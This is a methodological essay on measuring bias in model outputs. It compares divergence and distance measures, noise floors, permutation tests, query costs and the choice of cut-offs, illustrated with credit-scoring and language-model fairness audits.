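Many models give each person one fixed score, so a person's two outputs are either identical or don't overlap at all. Any change in the score then puts KL, JS and TV at their maximum values, and only W1 measures the size of the change. Averaged over people, TV is the share whose score changed, and JS is that share times ln 2.

In the example with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the average TV is 1 and the average W1 is 0.2. For fixed decisions, the average TV is the flip rate, which is usually what the auditor wants to know.

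If the model gives each person a probability for each answer, all four measures are informative. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that a flip rate does not count a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, because "yes" is still the likelier answer. For that person, TV is 0.10 and JS is 0.014.

Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. For comparison, they also tested a paraphrase that changed about as many words. The gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, and its average JS was 0.005 higher (with base-2 logarithms). In a regression that kept the direction of each change, making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15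 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer, though it could matter more for biographies whose log-odds were near zero.

Flip rates also depend on the starting probability. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tests how language models choose between two people in medical allocation. When the added fact was that someone is a caregiver, DeepSeek V4 Flash shifted its probabilities towards one of the two, "Person B", more than in any other test of any model. Yet its choice flipped to Person B in only 19% of cases, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini. In some cases, DeepSeek's probability of choosing Person B started so far below 0.5 that even a large rise left it below 0.5.

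A language model that writes free text has a distribution of answers for each person, but the auditor sees only samples from it. If she draws many answers per prompt, she can estimate a distance for each prompt and then average the distances, as Huang and colleagues do for sentiment. With one answer per setting, she learns only whether the two answers differ, and the result depends on how she pairs the randomness used to generate them.

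Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant with probability 0.5 under "man" and 0.4 under "woman". The total variation distance is 0.1, but two independent runs, one under each gender, give different decisions with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split this expected flip rate into two parts. The first is the average probability that two runs under the same gender differ, which is 0.49 here (0.50 for "man" and 0.48 for "woman"). The second is the square of the change in approval probability, 0.01. Almost all the flips would therefore occur without any change of gender.

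An auditor who controls the model's random numbers can choose a better coupling. She draws one number between 0 and 1 for the applicant and approves under each setting if that same number is below the setting's approval probability. The decisions then differ only if the number falls between 0.4 and 0.5, which happens 10% of the time, so the flip rate equals TV. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to text, including for bias detection, by reusing the original run's random noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shares the noise between two different models.

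Closed models rarely allow this. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) audits closed speech models with pairs of recordings of the same sentence in voices that differ in one trait, such as accent. It averages the distance between the paired responses and subtracts the average distance between responses to two recordings made to the same specification.

### Averages and worst cases

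An auditor who has a distance for each person still has to choose how to combine those distances. Álvarez faces the same choice when combining distances over several interventions and calls it normative. The mean describes the typical case, the maximum describes the worst case, and a weighted average reflects the auditor's priorities.

In the earlier example where 1% of applicants lose their whole score, the average W1 is 0.01 and the maximum is 1. An average of 0.01 still limits large harms somewhat, since at most a tenth of people can have a W1 of 0.10 or more. Limiting the maximum protects everyone, but a single odd record can determine the maximum, perhaps one that the intervention itself made unrealistic. The share of people whose W1 exceeds a stated tolerance is a compromise that one record cannot dominate.

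An average of absolute changes also leaves out their direction. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how far proxies for a protected trait shift each person's score. On the Adult census data, the proxies raised the scores of the favoured sex by 7.49 points on average and lowered those of the other by 7.95. With equal numbers of men and women, the signed average would be −0.23, which would hide the effect, and the average absolute shift would be large but would not show who lost. Signed averages reported by group show both the size of the effect and who lost.

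A model's scores can vary widely between names without consistently favoring any group, and the reverse can also happen. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same profile under six names that signal different races and genders. In two combinations of domain and prompt, one model's scores for a profile differed between names by more than its run-to-run variation would explain, but no group consistently scored higher. In four hiring tests, the spread was within run-to-run variation, yet names typical of white men consistently scored lowest. This effect was small, at 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the run-to-run variation.

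### Equal groups and unfair treatment of individuals

Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which two groups receive outcomes at the same rates but individuals are treated unfairly. One is the firm described earlier, which interviews enough minority candidates but not the strongest ones.

In another example, an advertiser shows an advertisement to members of a protected group who are likely to want the product and to other people who are unlikely to want it, so the two groups can see it equally often. A feature intervention would expose this rule, because changing a person's group would change whether they see the advertisement. But if half the population is interested in the product, the pooled rate would be the same whichever group everyone was assigned to, as with the scores of 0.4 and 0.6.

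Comparing each person with themselves also fails in the remaining example. In one culture the most talented students go into science and engineering, and in another they go into finance. An organization looking for talent selects people with a background in economics, so it picks the wrong members of the first group, even if it selects both groups at the same rate. It doesn't use group membership, so changing a person's recorded group leaves their outcome the same, and every distance is zero.

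Dwork and colleagues' rule compares different people with each other. It requires that the TV between two people's outputs not exceed the distance between those people. If the rule holds, the TV between two groups' pooled outputs is at most the W1 distance between the groups, computed with the same distance between people. The proof pairs the members of the two groups so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and that average is the W1 distance. The TV between each pair's outputs is at most the pair's distance, and the TV between the pooled outputs is at most the average TV across pairs. The rule therefore guarantees near-equal group outcomes only when the groups are similar for the task, and it depends on someone supplying a defensible distance between people.

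Models with equal group outcomes can still treat individuals very differently. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) compares three algorithms that satisfy demographic parity on law school data. The ranking of a random sample of 40 Black men varied greatly between the algorithms, so a man near the top under one could be far lower under another.

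## Sampling noise and verdicts that depend on the measure

Suppose an auditor runs the three-outcome lender 100 times with the gender field set to "man", then another 100 times without changing anything. The first batch might contain 20 rejections, 30 reviews and 50 approvals, and the second 17, 35 and 48. The TV distance between the batches is 0.05. Over many such repeats, a signed difference in approval rates would average out to zero. KL, JS, TV and W1 are never negative, so chance differences can't cancel, and their average, called the noise floor, stays above zero.

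### The size of the noise floor

The floor for JS follows from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution's outcomes are:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

JS is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of P and Q. A sample tends to have lower entropy than its source, because by chance some outcomes turn up too often and others hardly at all. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the size of this error, a result that goes back to a 1955 paper by Miller. With k possible outcomes and n independent draws, the sample's entropy is too low by about (k − 1)/(2n). The mixture combines both samples and so has 2n draws, which halves its error. When nothing has changed, the expected JS is therefore about

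(k − 1)/(2n) − (k − 1)/(4n) = (k − 1)/(4n)

*Denoising Diffusion Monte Carlo Electron Densities with Physically Informed Variance Stabilization* (2026) derives the same quantity for two noisy histograms in physics. It assumes the noise is independent across cells, which gives k/(4n), and then divides by ln 2 so that JS ranges from 0 to 1.

For k equally likely outcomes, the expected TV is about

√(k / (πn))

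Two samples of 300 draws from the same distribution over 50 outcomes have an expected JS of 0.04 and TV of 0.23. KL is about four times JS, or 0.16, as long as no outcome is missing from either sample.

The lender has only three outcomes, so its noise floors are lower. The table compares the real effect of changing the gender field with the average distance between two samples that were both drawn with the field set to "man".

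| Measure | Real effect | Floor, 100 outputs per sample | Floor, 10,000 outputs per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.0305 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| JS | 0.0078 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| TV | 0.10 | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| W1 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.005 |

The floors for KL and JS shrink in proportion to 1/n, and those for TV and W1 in proportion to 1/√n. KL and JS also grow roughly with the square of a shift, so their faster-shrinking floors don't make them more precise. With 100 outputs, the effect is about 1.3 times the floor for TV and for the square root of JS, and twice the floor for W1. W1 does better here because the gender change moves probability across the whole scale, while chance often moves it by only one step.

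These formulas assume independent draws on each side, as when an auditor compares two groups of people or samples a model's random answers. If the model gives each person one fixed score and the auditor scores the same people under both settings of a feature, the distance is exactly zero when the feature has no effect. The only randomness left is in which people the audit includes.

### Bins and bandwidths

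When an auditor bins continuous scores to compute TV or JS, using more bins adds noise. The expected TV between two samples of 300 scores from the same distribution is 0.10 with 10 equally full bins, 0.23 with 50 and 0.32 with 100. Using too few bins hides real differences.

Basu and Chanda (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms for Estimating Wasserstein and TV Distances*, balance the two errors by shrinking the bin width in proportion to n^(−1/3). Leaving constants aside, this gives about 7 bins for 300 scores between 0 and 1, and about 22 for 10,000. The error in TV shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes a sample about eight times as large. Their guarantee assumes that the density of scores has no sudden jumps. If a model returns only a few distinct scores, the auditor can treat each one as a category, and a sample four times as large is enough to halve the error.

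For KL, auditors often replace each score with a small bell curve, a method called kernel density estimation. Scott's rule, a common default, sets the curves' width, or bandwidth, to the standard deviation of the scores times n^(−1/5), which is 0.32 standard deviations for 300 scores. If the two true distributions are bell curves of equal width, this smoothing lowers KL by about 9%, because it widens both curves without moving them apart. Doubling the bandwidth increases the reduction to about 29%. A bandwidth that is too small raises KL, because it turns random clusters of scores into apparent differences.

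### Error rates for Wasserstein distance

W1 needs no bins. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected W1 between two samples of n scores from the same distribution is about 0.44/√n, or 0.026 when n is 300. Basu and Chanda obtain the same 1/√n rate with a method that stores only about √n numbers and can merge summaries from several sources. A regulator could use such summaries to combine data from a lender's branches without collecting every score.

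The error in W1 shrinks much more slowly for outputs with many dimensions, such as text embeddings. In d dimensions, with d at least 3, it typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving the error takes four times as many samples on a line, but about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions. Points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart, so even two samples from the same distribution have few close matches. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. They don't fill the space evenly, which helps, but an auditor should still expect a large noise floor.

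One remedy is to reduce each pair of texts to a single number before comparing distributions. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compute two lists of similarities, one between pairs of answers to the original prompt and one between answers to the original prompt and answers to the altered prompt. They then compare the two lists with JS. The test can detect only changes that affect these similarities, so a negative result doesn't show that the texts have the same distribution.

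### Permutation tests

A noise floor is an average, and individual samples will often exceed it. A permutation test shows whether a measured distance is larger than chance would usually produce. The auditor pools the outputs from both settings, deals them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance. She repeats this B times. If the distance reaches or exceeds the original in c of the shuffles, the p-value is

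(1 + c) / (1 + B)

If the feature has no effect, the labels "man" and "woman" are arbitrary, so the original distance is like the distance from any other random shuffle. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time. The test needs no formula for the noise. It also needs no new outputs, which matters because Rauba and colleagues expect calls to the model to be the main expense. They shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because scores that share an answer are not independent.

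*SWITi* (2026), which tests for visible seams in images that software has processed tile by tile, compares JS, KL, KS and W1 and notes that any distance can be used. The measures differ in how easily they detect a change, and the paper uses JS partly because KL can become infinite.

The shuffling has to match the design of the audit. If the same applicants appear under both settings, the auditor should randomly swap the two labels within each applicant. If one source produces many outputs, she should move them together. In their audit of speech models, Shamsaie and Modarressi reassign whole voices to groups, because 120 sentences in one voice still represent only one speaker. In a simulation with no real gap, their test gave a false alarm 5.8% of the time, against a target of 5%.

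*Spatial-Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry* (2026) shows that an untested value can mislead. It measures the mutual information, which is the weighted form of JS, between a cell's distance from a tissue boundary and whether the cell carries a certain protein. In a simulation with 567 cells and no real link, the estimate averaged 0.008 instead of zero. The researchers therefore compared their measured value of 0.030 with values from shuffled protein labels to judge its significance, rather than relying on its size.

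### Subtracting the noise floor

Shamsaie and Modarressi subtract the noise floor from the observed distance, which gives the right answer for some measures but not others. With 100 outputs per setting, the lender's real JS of 0.0078 would appear as about 0.013 on average, and subtracting the floor of 0.005 recovers it. The real TV of 0.10 would appear as about 0.13, and subtracting the floor of 0.077 leaves about 0.05, half the true value. Noise inflates TV less when the real change is large, because chance then rarely reverses the direction of a gap.

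For Wasserstein distances, *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) compares permutation tests with an estimator that Papp and Sherlock proposed in 2022. Their estimator subtracts a second transport cost that has the same expected value when P and Q are identical, so it averages zero in that case. The usual formula for its uncertainty also fails in that case, so a permutation test is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know whether anything changed.

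A language model's floor also depends on how it runs. In clinical tasks, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four models on their own machines, set to always pick the most likely token. Three gave the same answer every time, but two runs of the fourth gave different answers 2.7% of the time. With the same setting, a model on an outside company's servers gave different answers across runs 2.3% of the time. They recommend measuring the floor on the same system as the audit, under both versions of the prompt, and reporting it for each type of decision.

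### The cost of queries

The lender example needs thousands of outputs to bring the noise floor well below a small effect, and outside auditors often pay for each query. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of queries by choosing them carefully. It estimates the difference between two groups in how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, for example toxic comments above harmless ones.

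After each round of queries, they train two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as the scores allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow. The true gap should lie between these two estimates. They then query the comments on which the models disagree most, and stop when the range is narrow enough.

| Audited model | Target error | Hartmann and colleagues' method | Stratified random sampling |
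|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The savings are largest for the detector, which Hartmann and colleagues had made strongly biased, and smallest for the commercial model at the looser target. They compare groups without changing a feature, and their method estimates a difference in ranking accuracy rather than a distance between distributions, so an auditor who wants JS or W1 can't assume the same savings.

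Several auditors can also divide the queries among themselves. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), each auditor queries the language model separately, sends the others summary statistics, and estimates the demographic parity gap from the shared statistics. But a participant working with the model's provider could send false numbers that make the model look fair.

### Three measures on the same credit data

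Álvarez's German Credit experiment shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of measure. He fitted his two causal models, with and without a direct link from gender to credit risk, to 700 applicants and tested them on another 300. He set the gender of all 300 to female and measured the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities of good credit, then did the same with male and averaged the results. These distances measure how much the models disagree under the same intervention, not the effect of gender within one model. For illustration, he counted any distance above 0.1 as a disagreement.

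He ran two versions of the comparison. The interventional version recomputes savings, loan size and the other variables that gender influences, but ignores each applicant's own background factors. The counterfactual version keeps those factors, as in Kusner and colleagues' method.

| Version and setting | W2 | KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, all female | 0.052 | 0.911 | 0.460 |
| Interventional, all male | 0.026 | 0.272 | 0.397 |
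| Interventional, average | 0.039 | 0.591 | 0.428 |
| Counterfactual, all female | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.243 |
| Counterfactual, all male | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.200 |
| Counterfactual, average | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.222 |

Average KL and TV both exceed 0.1 in the interventional version, but only TV does in the counterfactual version. W2 is almost the same in both, while KL in the counterfactual version is a fifteenth of its interventional value. The interventional scores lie in a narrow band, so a small shift leaves little overlap between the distributions. The counterfactual version keeps each applicant's background factors, which spreads the scores out, so the same shift produces smaller KL and TV values.

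Álvarez repeated the comparison with other pairs of causal models:

| Difference between the two models | Version | W2 | KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the gender link (all male) | Interventional | 0.079 | 1.098 | 0.653 |
| Weight of the gender link (all male) | Counterfactual | 0.076 | 0.115 | 0.257 |
| Direct link from age | Interventional | 0.037 | 3.713 | 1.000 |
| Direct link from gender, tree-based model | Counterfactual | 0.018 | about 0 | 0.185 |

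Álvarez writes that only TV exceeds the cut-off in the second row, but the KL of 0.115 does too. In both tables, W2 is below the 0.1 cut-off in every row and TV is above it in every row, so whether an auditor found disagreement would have depended on which of the two they had chosen.

### How much of the TV is noise

Álvarez estimated TV with 50 bins and 300 applicants. With those settings, two independent samples from the same distribution would give a TV of about 0.23, close to his counterfactual average of 0.222. His samples are not independent, because the same 300 people appear in both, so two identical models would give a TV of exactly zero. But once a model shifts scores by more than the width of a bin, each bin holds mostly different people under the two models, and the counts vary almost as much as they would in independent samples.

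His confidence intervals show the same pattern. He resampled the 300 applicants 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recomputed each distance. For the average counterfactual TV, the middle 95% of the results runs from 0.238 to 0.363, above the original estimate of 0.222. Álvarez notes that intervals of this type need not contain the original estimate. Resampling probably raised TV by adding more noise. The interval for W2, 0.036 to 0.039, contains its estimate of 0.037.

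A rough calculation suggests that about half of the estimated counterfactual TV is noise. In the age experiment, the counterfactual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and with everyone's age set to 43, the two models' scores are 0.033 apart in W2. Two normal distributions with that spread and shift have a KL of 0.028, close to his estimate of 0.029, but a TV of 0.09, compared with his estimate of 0.183. The real scores may not be normally distributed, but the close match for KL makes the TV of 0.09 plausible. If it is right, the true TV is near the cut-off of 0.1, not well above it.

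### What the distances mean for approvals

Álvarez also compared each model's scores with everyone set to female and with everyone set to male, which is closer to an audit of one lender. In the counterfactual version, the distances were larger for the model with the direct gender link than for the one without it. But removing the link increased the distance when a tree-based model predicted credit risk. The interventional W2 between the two settings was 0.111 without the link and 0.077 with it, because the tree-based model recovered part of the gender effect from the other variables.

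He then computed the gap in approval rates at every possible score cut-off. With the direct link, the interventional gap was largest at 0.70, the cut-off he used for approvals. The counterfactual gaps at 0.70 were smaller, at 15.0 percentage points against women with the link and 3.7 points in their favour without it.

At a threshold of 0.70, the interventional gap is −45.0 points with the link and +9.7 without it, a difference of 54.7. The two models' approval rates at that threshold must therefore differ by at least 27 points, averaged over the two gender settings. The average W2 for the same scores is 0.039, far below Álvarez's cut-off of 0.1. The low W2 accurately reflects the average change in the score, but "no disagreement" would be the wrong verdict for a lender that approves at 0.70.

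### Reporting all three with one cut-off

Álvarez advises auditors to report all three distances with confidence intervals, and to show how the verdict changes as the cut-off moves. The three together are more informative than a single number. For example, a small W2 with a large TV suggests that many scores moved a little. But reporting all three doesn't settle the verdict, and an auditor who can choose among them afterwards can usually find one that gives the verdict she wants.

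The shared cut-off makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Álvarez says that 0.1 is only illustrative and that each distance may need its own cut-off. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation reach a TV of 0.1 when their means are 0.25 standard deviations apart, and a KL of 0.1 when they are 0.45 apart. If that standard deviation is 0.14, they reach a W2 of 0.1 only when their means are 0.71 standard deviations apart.

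If the auditor sets a TV limit of 0.10, the matching limits for these curves are 0.032 for KL and 0.035 for W2. The averages in Álvarez's counterfactual version were 0.039 for KL and 0.037 for W2, so all three measures would narrowly exceed their limits and lead to the same verdict. The matching limit for W2 would be lower if the scores were less spread out, so she has to recalculate it for each model.

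### Six distances on the same answers

Rauba and colleagues also applied several distances to one audit. They asked a language model a medical question, then asked it again after telling it to act as one of eight characters. They expected the answers to stay the same for four medical roles and to change for a comedian, a robot from the future, a peer reviewer and a child. They ran a permutation test for each distance, so they didn't need a common cut-off. Three of the distances were versions of the energy distance, which compares the typical gap between answers from different prompts with the typical gap between answers to the same prompt.

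| Distance | Medical roles with a significant change | Other roles with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Energy distance (three versions) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Euclidean | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Wasserstein | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| JS | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Calibrating each measure against its own noise didn't remove the disagreement, because some measures detect smaller changes than others. The energy distance probably picked up slight changes of wording in the medical roles. Its cosine version was 0.01 for the doctor and 0.14 for the child. JS was 0.20 for the doctor but not significant, so a JS that would be alarming for exact distributions can be ordinary noise in this design. Rauba and colleagues stress that the measures show similar patterns across the roles, which is broadly true of the sizes of the distances but not of the verdicts.

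Testing many features or personas raises the chance of false alarms. With eight independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, here giving about 0.6%. The auditor then needs more outputs to detect the same effect.

### Justifying a cut-off

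A significance test shows whether an effect exists, not whether it matters, because with enough outputs even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point becomes significant. Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly describe the noise floor as a reference for interpreting a flip rate, not a decision threshold. The auditor has to base the cut-off on the harm they want to prevent.

An auditor of a lender can set a limit on TV by choosing the largest gap in approval rates she would accept, say 5 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of at most 0.005 guarantees that the gap stays within that limit. For prices, she can set a limit on W1 as an amount of money. The conventional cut-offs for the population stability index have no such basis.

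The effect of harmless rewording is a second reference point for setting a cut-off. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had found racial bias and added paraphrases for comparison. Four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching significant effect from paraphrasing. A cut-off below the effect of a paraphrase would fail models for being sensitive to wording in general. The demographic effect still matters, though, since a model that reacts strongly to every change may also treat women worse.

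The auditor also has to decide whether uncertainty counts for or against the model. If she fails a model only when the distance is significantly above the cut-off, a small audit will pass almost any model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports the smallest effect its design could detect and sets equivalence margins, limits within which a difference counts as negligible. In an equivalence test, a model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margins. If a lender approves about half of applicants, the auditor needs about 540 independent decisions per setting to show, at the usual 5% error rate, that the gap in approval rates is under 5 percentage points, even if the observed gap is zero.

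Results close to a cut-off can change for reasons unrelated to fairness. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept models, records and decision thresholds fixed and varied only how computers stored and multiplied the numbers. A 24-billion-parameter language model that predicted employment status had a gap of 5.67 percentage points between men and women, which failed a 5-point limit. A common 8-bit version had a gap of 4.17 points and passed. That version selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the original, and it failed when Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the original.

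The numerical format changed a verdict between pass and fail only when the sampling interval for the gap contained the limit. For the smaller language model and two of the simpler models, reduced-precision formats changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose intervals contained the limit and none of the other 43. An auditor can therefore report a pass if the interval lies below the limit, a fail if it lies above, and an inconclusive result if it contains the limit. She should set the measure, the bins, the limit and the number of outputs before she runs the model.
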